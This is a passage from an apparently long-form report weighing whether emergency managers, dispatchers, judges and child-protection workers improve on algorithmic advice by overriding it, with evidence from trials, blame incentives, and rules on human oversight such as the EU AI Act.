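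The last difference is the baseline. Ghosh and colleagues report a 49% improvement over the Weather Service's model, whose average score was 0.53. That model ran without a forecaster and without the recent river readings that the hybrid had, so the figure doesn't show whether the hybrid is more accurate than human forecasters. The university's press release says that the hybrid can predict floods more accurately than current methods used across the United States, but McEachran and colleagues found that forecasters were more accurate for the first 12–18 hours.

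Those first hours matter most in a small, steep basin like Hanalei's, where the river may rise and fall within them. On a large river with several days' warning, the later hours matter more, and an agency in the upper Midwest might let the hybrid take over after 18 hours. A California agency that copied this rule would probably make its forecasts worse. Neither study tested having a forecaster supervise the model and step in occasionally, though many agencies would probably choose that arrangement.

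The hybrid could also help places that have no forecast. The Weather Service often needs at least five years of river data to calibrate its models, but a town may be able to pay for a gauge for only a year or two. Ghosh and colleagues trained their model on simulated river flows and then on half a year of real data, and it scored 0.68, compared with 0.18 without the simulations. If it doesn't use the software, such a town may have to rely on a manager's guess rather than an expert forecaster's correction.

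Another approach is to write down what forecasters know and have software follow it. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Community HydroAgent*, built a system in which a language model compares an approaching storm with similar past floods and estimates a range for the river's peak and total volume. The range determines which settings a conventional flood model uses, and a human expert reviews the work at three points. On the South Yamhill River in the United States, the estimated range captured the peak in 10 of 14 floods and the volume in 11. The flood model's forecasts were better with each of the five language models tested than when the same procedure ran without one. These results show that written-down expertise helps the software, but the study did not compare the system with a forecaster, so it is still unclear whether the software can match an expert.

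### A better forecast is not a better evacuation

Forecast skill is how close a prediction comes to what the storm or river does. Decision quality is whether people made the best choice they could with what they knew at the time. Forecast skill often improves without an improvement in decision quality. In the cost-loss model, a more accurate probability changes the decision only if it crosses the threshold at which protective action becomes worthwhile.

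A more accurate hurricane forecast can make little difference to local officials' decisions. The Center issues warnings 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds. At that range, DeepMind's Atlantic track error in 2025 was 34.8 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 41.9, a difference of about seven. The forecast cone on the Center's 2026 maps, drawn to contain two thirds of past errors, is 98 miles wide at 36 hours. Most counties inside the cone would still be inside it if the centre line moved by seven miles, and their officials would face the same decision.

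An extra day of warning could matter most in counties whose roads make evacuation slow. DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that their model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times. A county that needs 60 hours to empty an island over one causeway has to act on the three-day forecast, so this improvement could prevent a needless or late evacuation. A county that can clear its coast in ten hours gains little, because it can wait for a much better forecast.

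Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. Cangialosi and colleagues found that a few very large errors raise the Center's average track error above its typical error. An emergency manager may prefer a forecast that is usually slightly less accurate but rarely disastrously wrong, and average error cannot identify that forecast. Track forecasts also do not predict storm surge, rainfall or how far the winds extend.

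Even an excellent forecast has to reach people who can act on it. In a commentary on flood warnings, Tran and colleagues describe a review of six of the century's deadliest and costliest weather disasters, including Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines in 2013. In all six, the forecasts were adequate or fairly good, and the failures were in communicating warnings and responding to them. Forecasters predicted Haiyan's landfall accurately two days ahead, but many residents did not understand the term "storm surge", and weaknesses in government prevented an effective evacuation. More than 7,000 people died. During the 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium, which killed over 220, many residents did not receive the official warnings in time.

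Reviews of disasters cover only cases where something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often a good forecast prevented a disaster. Tran and colleagues also cite estimates that flood warning systems have cut deaths worldwide by up to 43%. Better forecasting is worth having, but a county whose warnings don't reach people at night would probably save more lives by fixing that than by replacing a forecaster with a better model.

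The hurricane and flood studies all scored predictions of a hazard, not decisions to evacuate, open a shelter or send crews to one district before another. None compared software with an emergency manager. The results therefore don't show whether the river town's manager or its software should choose when to clear the low-lying streets.

Such decisions are harder to score than forecasts. Researchers can check a flood forecast against a river gauge, but they can't measure how many people would have died if a town had not been evacuated. They would also have to separate bad choices from bad luck. Wildfire forecasts are hard to score too, because crews try to stop the fire from spreading as predicted. If a fire stops short of a town it was predicted to reach, the forecast may have been wrong, or firefighters may have acted on it and stopped the fire.

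An exercise could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could give managers and software the same archived forecasts, hour by hour, along with the town's road capacity, shelter places and agreed costs, and have each choose when to act. To compare the decisions directly, they could score each one against what the river did, using the same assumptions about how many people would obey. The managers would be under less stress than in a real emergency, and the results would depend on those assumptions. But the exercise could cover dozens of floods in a few days, more than most managers see in a career.

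## Do people override algorithms at the right moments?

A flood model can be more accurate than a manager on average and still be wrong on a particular night, and the manager may recognize the error. Whether a county gains by allowing overrides depends on how the manager and the model perform on the nights when they disagree. A manager with the worse overall record could still be right on most of those nights.

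People can make two opposite mistakes with software's advice. *Automation bias* is following a system's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The other mistake is rejecting good advice. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Algorithm aversion is one cause of such rejections, but people may also have good reasons for them.

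Most of the field evidence comes from dispatchers, judges and child-protection workers. Emergency officials themselves appear in one experiment.

### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and then talk the caller through chest compressions. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions, according to *To explain or not to explain?*. Dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing more than a fifth of cardiac arrests.

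Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed calls as they happened and updated its estimate every second of the chance that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a set threshold, a random number generator decided whether an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or stayed hidden. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, and the software processed 169,049 calls. The researchers later checked a national registry to see which patients had really had an arrest.

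Over all these calls, the software flagged 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Yet showing dispatchers the alerts made little difference. They recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden. A gap this large would arise about 15% of the time if the alerts had no effect (p = 0.15). Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software typically detected it some 20 seconds earlier.

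Both groups' recognition rates are well above 77.5% because the comparison included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were also easier for dispatchers to recognise. Dispatchers who saw no alerts recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten points. By a rough calculation, their result is compatible with effects from slight harm to a gain of about seven points, so the alerts may have helped somewhat.

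Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. If dispatchers had heeded every alert they saw, they would have recognised 22 more arrests. If they had also seen and heeded the hidden alerts, they would have recognised another 32.

The software also raised 4,283 false alerts. Dispatchers sent the full cardiac-arrest response in 2,764 of these cases and a lesser response in the other 1,519. Following every alert would have meant 1,519 more full responses, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

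About 18% of all the alerts were real arrests. But obeying the software could have changed the outcome only on the roughly 1,573 calls that dispatchers had judged differently, and only about 3% of those were real (54 arrests and 1,519 false alarms). The share is lower because dispatchers had already recognised most of the real arrests that the software flagged. Half of the alerts never appeared on a screen, so the 3% figure describes how well dispatchers judged the calls, whether or not they saw an alert.

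By the cost-loss rule, a full response to those 1,573 calls would have been worthwhile only if missing an arrest was at least 29 times as bad as sending a full response. Many people would accept that trade-off for a chance to save a life, and the extra work came to about three responses a day, or 2.7% more ambulance dispatches. But recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm may reach somebody else late. Whether it was wrong to ignore the alerts therefore depends on a value judgement, which the service could have made in advance by setting a threshold.

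The alerts might have been worth heeding, even with only one real arrest in every 29 alerts, if accepting one had meant only taking a few seconds to ask the caller again whether the patient was breathing.

Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. Hildt suggests that they may have lacked training, lacked trust in software that gave no reasons for its alerts, or been put off by the many false alerts. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2018, so newer software might raise fewer false alerts. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only three on recognising cardiac arrests and starting the emergency response, two of them by Blomberg's team.

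### Choosing which patient goes first

A newer trial in Sweden had a better result with a different kind of advice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when an ambulance became free and two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The software scored each patient's risk and marked the one with the highest score, and chance again decided whether the dispatcher saw the mark. The researchers judged each choice by a standard score of how ill each patient was, based on the vital signs that ambulance crews measured on arrival.

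In 1,245 such moments at two dispatch centres, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time when they saw the mark and 62.5% of the time when they didn't. Ties counted as correct, so random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Seeing the mark therefore nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance. Dispatchers who saw it also sent the ambulance sooner, after a median of 96 seconds instead of 202.

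The evidence for the gain is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and they warn that rerunning the random procedure that fills in missing vital signs can make it nonsignificant.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the software's choice 80.9% of the time when they could see that choice, compared with 54.0% when they could not. So in roughly a quarter of cases, they followed a recommendation they would not have reached alone, which is known as *deference*. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons, nearly all because a dispatcher had repeated them before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the software's choice had at first been hidden, and some dispatchers were probably repeating the comparison in the hope of seeing it.

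Dispatchers overrode the software in 19.1% of cases. Following it every time would have raised their score from 68.3% to 72.2%. That 3.9-point difference comes entirely from the overrides, so in those cases the software's choice must have been right about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatcher's (3.9 divided by 0.191).

The dispatchers also made little use of the software's confidence level when deciding whether to override it. The mark was red when confidence was high and orange when it was low. The software's choice was right in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Leaving only the low-confidence cases to the dispatchers would have given a score of 71.8%, about the same as always following the software.

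These overrides are easier to criticise than the ones in Copenhagen. One ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, so following the software did not require another ambulance. Dispatchers had also left out cases in which distance or conditions at the scene mattered, which removed some of the best reasons for disagreeing. They may still have known something about a patient that the vital signs did not show. An emergency manager faces a similar choice when two neighbourhoods need the only available buses. Deciding whether to evacuate at all is more like the Copenhagen case, because evacuating on a false alarm costs money and carries risks.

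### Experiments on emergency decisions

An experiment can show what people do when the software is wrong, because the researchers control the errors. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. For each case, they listened to a report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. In some cases a display summarised the key facts as they came in, and in others it also gave a recommendation at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

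Clinicians' odds of a correct answer were 80% higher with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. But the recommendation can't explain the whole gain. Clinicians who were going to see a recommendation were right 64% of the time when they settled on an answer before it appeared, compared with 56% for equally early answers without any support. In about a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

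The table shows what clinicians did when a recommendation contradicted an answer they had already given.

| Clinician's first answer | Recommendation | Changed the answer | Kept the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 15 | 51 |
| Correct | Wrong | 2 | 29 |

Clinicians accepted 23% of the recommendations that would have corrected a mistake and 6% of those that would have misled them. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly stuck to their first answer, and twelve ignored every recommendation. One emergency physician found a contrary recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found being contradicted "discomfiting". The numbers are small, and evacuations usually allow more time to reconsider.

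In an experiment published in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu showed 322 Chinese emergency officials AI recommendations that varied in whether the reasoning matched the officials' own and whether the AI expressed empathy. Matching reasoning made officials much more willing to adopt the advice, and empathy had a weaker effect. Zhong and Xu think familiar reasoning gives officials a justification they can defend if things go wrong.

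This is the most direct evidence on emergency officials, but it concerns whether they accept advice, not whether they accept the right advice. The difference matters most when the software disagrees with an official for a good reason. In the river town, a manager who has seen twenty quiet winters would readily accept advice based on those winters, and that advice would be wrong on the night the levee failed. An agency that made its software more agreeable could end up with fewer overrides and worse decisions. *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where an empathic system may make wrong advice harder to reject.

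Greater trust in an algorithm doesn't always change what people do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies of clinicians. Of these, 28 found more trust in the AI or more willingness to use it, but only 11 found an improvement in how clinicians acted on its advice.

Training may help people judge when to trust software. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its merits more closely than did that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets are not yet experienced officers, and the researchers couldn't prove that training made the difference. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people miss more of a system's errors when it is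 consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Emergency managers could therefore find it hardest to question flood software that has been right for years.

### Bail judges and child-protection workers

Judges in the United States decide whether to release defendants before trial, often after seeing an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who frequently overrode such an algorithm. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

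Judging these overrides is difficult because nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, so their cases help show what would have happened. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates disagreement over the facts from disagreement over the threshold, the two kinds that arose in the river town. Being more cautious than the algorithm does not by itself make a judge look better or worse in this comparison, but being worse at predicting misconduct makes a judge look worse.

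Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings in hiring and medicine. Managers made worse hires when they often overrode an algorithm, and many doctors departed from heart-treatment guidelines in ways that were no better than random.

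The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on characteristics such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. An agency will learn little about whose overrides to trust from years of service or the number of overrides, so it has to score the overrides themselves.

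The form of the advice also affects how people use it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks these recommendations may protect judges' reputations if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Emergency software that displays "evacuate" may similarly influence managers, beyond the effect of the probability behind it.

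Child-protection workers used an algorithm more successfully. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of the families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and workers used the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

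Children whose teams saw the scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the number of investigations did not rise. Surprisingly, these teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose better which of them to investigate. Among the highest-scoring children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose teams had seen the score came to much less harm afterwards than those whose teams had not.

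Grimon and Mills explain this by noting that the score drew mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. When workers had the score, their notes referred more often to changes in the family's situation and to the other children in the home. Most of the benefit came from complicated reports, including those in which workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. Having the history in one number probably left the teams more time to think about the new information.

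Other child-protection workers seem to notice when a tool is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases.

The judges' failures and the social workers' success do not necessarily conflict, because the studies make different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared workers who had an algorithm with workers who did not, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone. A judge could override badly and still do better with the algorithm than without it. The law prevented Grimon and Mills from letting the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how it would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. Workers with the algorithm did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was within the margin of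 error. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

Grimon and Mills consider their result consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues on combining people with AI. They stress that the workers in their study had information the algorithm lacked and knew what went into the score. In the river town, the dredged channel is the manager's only advantage of that kind.

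Child-protection teams have far more practice than emergency managers. They meet every weekday and judge thousands of reports, while a manager may face one serious disagreement with the software in a year. But practice alone does not ensure good overrides, since bail judges also hear many cases and most of them still overrode the algorithm badly. A judge seldom sees what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a manager who orders an evacuation similarly seldom sees what would have happened if people had stayed.

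### How an agency can score its overrides

An agency can find out whether its managers' overrides help if its log records both the manager's probability estimate and the software's before anyone knows the outcome. If there is time, the manager should write down an estimate before seeing the software's, as hurricane specialists could before opening the models. In the Swedish trial, the dispatch system stored the software's choice automatically, even when dispatchers could not see it, so the comparison did not depend on anyone's memory. The log should also include floods that came without any alert, so that the agency can see when managers and software missed the same ones.

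Next, the agency should separate the overrides by direction and compare hits with false alarms. Suppose that a state pools the logs of many towns with the river town's 10% threshold and its costs of 2 million for an evacuation and 20 million for a missed flood. The log might show the following:

| Override | Nights | Floods | Cost of what managers did | Cost of following the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
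| Software advised evacuating, manager waited | 60 | 3 | 60 million | 120 million |
| Software advised waiting, manager evacuated | 40 | 1 | 80 million | 20 million |

The managers were right to wait, because floods came on only 5% of those nights, below the 10% threshold. Their extra evacuations were a mistake, because floods came on only 2.5% of those nights. Counting the three floods they missed would have given the opposite impression. The 3% figure from Copenhagen belongs in the same kind of table, and a dispatch service could use it after deciding how many extra responses it would accept for each recognised cardiac arrest.

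When a manager moves a care home to the front of the list, the agency has to judge that override by whether it served the agreed aim, because the river's height will not show whether the decision was wise.

After an evacuation, the agency also can't observe how many people would have died without it. For floods, it can score against the river's height instead of deaths, because evacuating people doesn't change the height. Similarly, the Swedish researchers used vital signs from when the ambulance crew arrived, before treatment. This approach works less well when the response changes the hazard, as when crews hold back a fire or raise a levee with sandbags. The agency then has to log what the crews did and either estimate how far the hazard would have gone without their work or leave those events out of the score.

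The method used on bail judges could also help. If a roster decides which nights each duty officer works, officers face similar conditions over time. A regional agency could compare officers who order protective action equally often and see who misses fewer floods, so that an officer would not look more skilled just for being more cautious.

A single county will rarely have enough events to show whether its manager overrides the software at the right moments. Suppose the software advises evacuation once a year, each time estimating a 15% chance of a flood, and the manager estimates 5% and waits. The chance of no flood in ten years is 60% if the manager's estimates are correct and 20% if the software's are, so ten years without a flood is only mild evidence for the manager. One flood in ten years would be almost no evidence either way, since its probability is 32% if the manager is right and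 35% if the software is.

If twenty such counties pooled their records, they would have 200 overrides. A total of about 10 floods would support the managers, a total of about 30 would support the software, and chance would rarely make one result look like the other. But one storm can flood many neighbouring rivers on the same night, so twenty counties in one valley provide much less evidence than twenty spread across a country. Pooling also shows only how managers do as a group. The Swedish trial needed almost four years and more than a thousand cases to detect a modest improvement, and no emergency manager will have that many evacuations to learn from.

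Smaller decisions can supply more cases. A county may close roads or put crews on standby dozens of times a year, and the manager's judgment can differ from the software's recommendation each time. Records of these decisions would show whether the manager improves on the software on ordinary nights. They would be weaker evidence about an unprecedented flood, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. A manager who does very well on road closures would still need testing on data from past large floods.

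## Who really decides, and who answers for the outcome?

A log of overrides is worth keeping only if managers feel free to override. If the river town's software proposed an action on every wet night for five years and the emergency manager approved each one within a minute, the log would be empty. The manager would still hold formal authority, but most of the decision would have come earlier, from the people who set the 10% threshold, chose which districts the software could propose clearing, and decided what happens if nobody responds.

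### From the case officer to the system designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces a shift of this kind in Dutch public agencies. Until the mid-1960s, officials at the education ministry had great freedom to decide how much each student needed. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for a degree.

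At first, computers stored the files and printed the decisions. Printing the decisions required standard categories, and once the ministry had those, it could automate the assessment too. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They remained formally responsible for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

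Discretion had passed to the designers and legal staff who turned the law into code. They had to decide what vague terms meant and which exceptions to allow, and an administrative court later rejected the way they had programmed the rules on travel expenses. A designer's mistake affects every student until somebody challenges it, whereas an official's odd judgment affects only the students whose cases that official handles.

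Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and left open whether policing or nursing would go the same way. By that standard, dispatch is the emergency work most open to the shift, since call handlers already follow scripts. Evacuation is the least open, because in Texas the decision rests on a county judge's own opinion and years may pass between cases. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument to organisations that use data science to allocate resources, which is closer to what emergency software does.

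Software can also shift authority over an evacuation without automating the decision. Jensen and colleagues at RAND concluded that IT departments, procurement offices and senior leaders largely determine which products reach an emergency management office. Some local governments buy through contracts that another government negotiated. Others use a purchasing card or a free subscription, so the same product may get a long review in one county and almost none in the next. Fewer than 1% of the products came with a claim to follow either of the two main AI governance standards. The study did not examine who sets the thresholds inside the products, but a one-person office that did not choose its software probably did not choose the settings either.

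Those settings matter most when the manager is hard to reach. One version of the flood software might draft an evacuation order at 10% and hold it until the manager approves. Another might issue the order at 10% unless the manager cancels it within 20 minutes. The manager can reject the order in both. But if the manager is driving through a valley at night with no phone signal, only the second version issues the order, so whoever chose the version decided whether people would be woken and told to leave.

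The list of options has a similar effect. If the screen offers only "clear the district" and "no action", a manager can still think of moving the care home's residents at dusk and leaving everyone else in place, but would have to arrange it by phone, without the maps and bus lists that the software produces for its own options.

Approving an algorithm's proposals easily becomes a habit. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) discusses research teams, but its test also applies well to emergency managers. A person's approval is substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and genuinely refuse. Otherwise it risks becoming "ceremonial". A duty officer who receives thirty proposals an hour during a storm has two minutes to consider each one and act on it. That is too little time to check a rain gauge, and after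 a month of sound proposals few people would try.

### The moral crumple zone

An officer who approves thirty proposals an hour is still on record as having approved the one that goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was the person who faced possible criminal charges.

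Elish's fullest example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported "human error", but later accounts described a badly designed control room, a filter that had given trouble for weeks and managers who had skimped on valve testing. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to explanations that consider only their mistakes.

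Emergency officials often state the opposite principle. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates and a former deputy defence minister, said on the Emirates panel that Khaleej Times covered that if a system recommends a wrong decision, responsibility lies with "the person who presses the button". But he also warned that when the metrics are wrong, "everything can look fine on the screen". In that case, the person at the button has no reason to hesitate, and blaming them will not correct the metrics.

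Elish's idea does not excuse everybody who works with software. A manager who had six hours, a working telephone and a deputy standing on the bridge had real control, and an inquiry can fairly ask why nobody called the deputy. The idea applies much better to a dispatcher with seconds to decide, or to a manager whose screen kept showing the last good reading from a gauge the river had already swept away.

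### How blame changes the decision

People also think about blame before they decide. Suppose an emergency manager cares only about avoiding blame, measured in points. If the software advises evacuation and the manager waits, a flood brings 100 points because the manager ignored a recorded warning. A needless evacuation brings only 2 because the software recommended it. If the software advises waiting, a missed flood brings only 20 points because the manager can cite its advice, while a needless evacuation brings 10 because the manager alone chose it.

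Suppose the manager estimates the chance of a flood as *q*. Evacuating brings less blame on average when *q* times the blame for a missed flood is greater than (1 − *q*) times the blame for a needless evacuation. The manager therefore has two different thresholds.

| Software's advice | Blame for a missed flood | Blame for a needless evacuation | Manager evacuates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 100 | 2 | 2% |
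| Wait | 20 | 10 | 33% |

The town's threshold for evacuating is 10%. A manager who puts the chance at 5% will evacuate if that is the software's recommendation, although the town would do better to wait. A manager who puts it at 25% will wait if the recommendation is to wait, although the town should be evacuating the low streets. In both cases the manager can defer to the software without trusting it at all.

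The points are invented, but two findings already described suggest the same thing. Zhong and Xu thought Chinese emergency officials liked familiar reasoning partly because they could defend it afterwards, and Albright thought lenient recommendations protected bail judges' reputations. Both are interpretations of behaviour, and neither study measured fear of blame directly.

Fear of blame can also produce overrides. If the public never hears what the software advised, or thinks an official should have known better, a missed flood counts 100 points against the manager even if the software advised waiting. The threshold for evacuating then drops from 33% to 9%, and the manager will often evacuate against the software's advice. If voters also forgive false alarms, so that a needless evacuation counts 2 points against the manager instead of 10, the threshold drops to 2% and the town will evacuate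 many times. In a resort in August, a needless evacuation may be the mistake that ends the manager's career, and fear of blame will then make the manager reluctant to evacuate.

Following the system protects a manager only if the employer approved it. Grist reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI. At those agencies, a manager who follows a private chatbot and is wrong has also broken a rule. That manager has a strong reason to keep quiet about the chatbot, so an inquiry may never learn where the advice came from.

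Fear of blame may even discourage an agency from buying good software, because officials who miss a flood can be accused of ignoring a warning if there is a forecast on file. New Zealand's June bill addresses part of the problem by giving protection from civil claims over warnings withheld as well as warnings issued. If it covered only one, officials would have an incentive to err in that direction. But the bill doesn't protect managers from hostile inquiries, press criticism or dismissal, which are what most of them have to fear.

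### What the law says about human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters and ambulances. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" their output, and stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (original wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

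None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A city ambulance service could therefore run today's triage software unchanged for more than three years.

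The Act's wording is unclear about which emergency software counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) work through examples.

| Software | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Listens to calls and helps the call-taker spot life-threatening emergencies | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's spread and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
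| Models floods or fires in general, with no link to dispatch | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Interprets weather risks so that crews can take up positions in advance | Exempt, because analysts and a commander confirm the output |

Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest software would fall in the first row. The river town's flood forecast would probably not be classed as high-risk, but its ordered list of streets might be, because the draft counts organisations that carry out evacuations among possible emergency services. All this is provisional. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that there is no formal timetable for adoption and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret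 the Act bindingly.

The exemption in the last row is awkward. A tool for positioning crews is exempt from the duties because a commander will confirm its output, but the duties are meant to make that confirmation a real check. If the commander approves the list without looking at the weather data, the tool decides where the crews go, and no rule requires anyone to have trained the commander to question it.

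In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which classed AI as "high-impact" when its output was a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversaw those decisions. The memorandum presumed that AI was high-impact if it performed safety-critical functions in dams or emergency services, among other infrastructure. It gave federal agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, training for operators, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum bound only federal agencies, so it did not cover a county that bought flood software with its own money.

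State law reaches further down, to local governments. In Texas, Senate Bill 1964 of 2025 told the state's Department of Information Resources to write a code of ethics for AI used by state agencies and local governments, and the code must address human oversight. That requirement is much weaker than a right to override an AI system, but a Texas county judge already has that right under the state's disaster law.

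### Does a right to override protect anyone?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules of this kind mostly fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and made two objections. The first is that people generally can't do what the policies require, since they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The second is that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, while vendors and senior officials pass responsibility to front-line staff.

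Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Some of the evidence from dispatchers and judges supports Green's first objection. Swedish dispatchers overrode a risk score about as often when its confidence was high as when it was low, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. The EU's exemption for crew-positioning tools closely fits the second objection.

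One reply is that the policies Green criticizes ask too little, and that stronger rules would work better. The AI Act requires human overseers to have training, authority and support. Specialists quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, concede that oversight can't catch everything and depends on whether the overseer knows enough to notice when something is wrong. The child-protection teams in Colorado knew what went into their score and what it left out, and the children they dealt with came to less harm. So oversight can work when an agency creates the right conditions for it.

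*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also keep a service running when the system fails, slow down a process that should not be fast, or give people affected by a decision a human to deal with. An emergency manager who rarely improves on the flood forecast may still be needed when the internet goes down. The three scholars want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs a person is meant to do, because someone suited to one may be useless for another.

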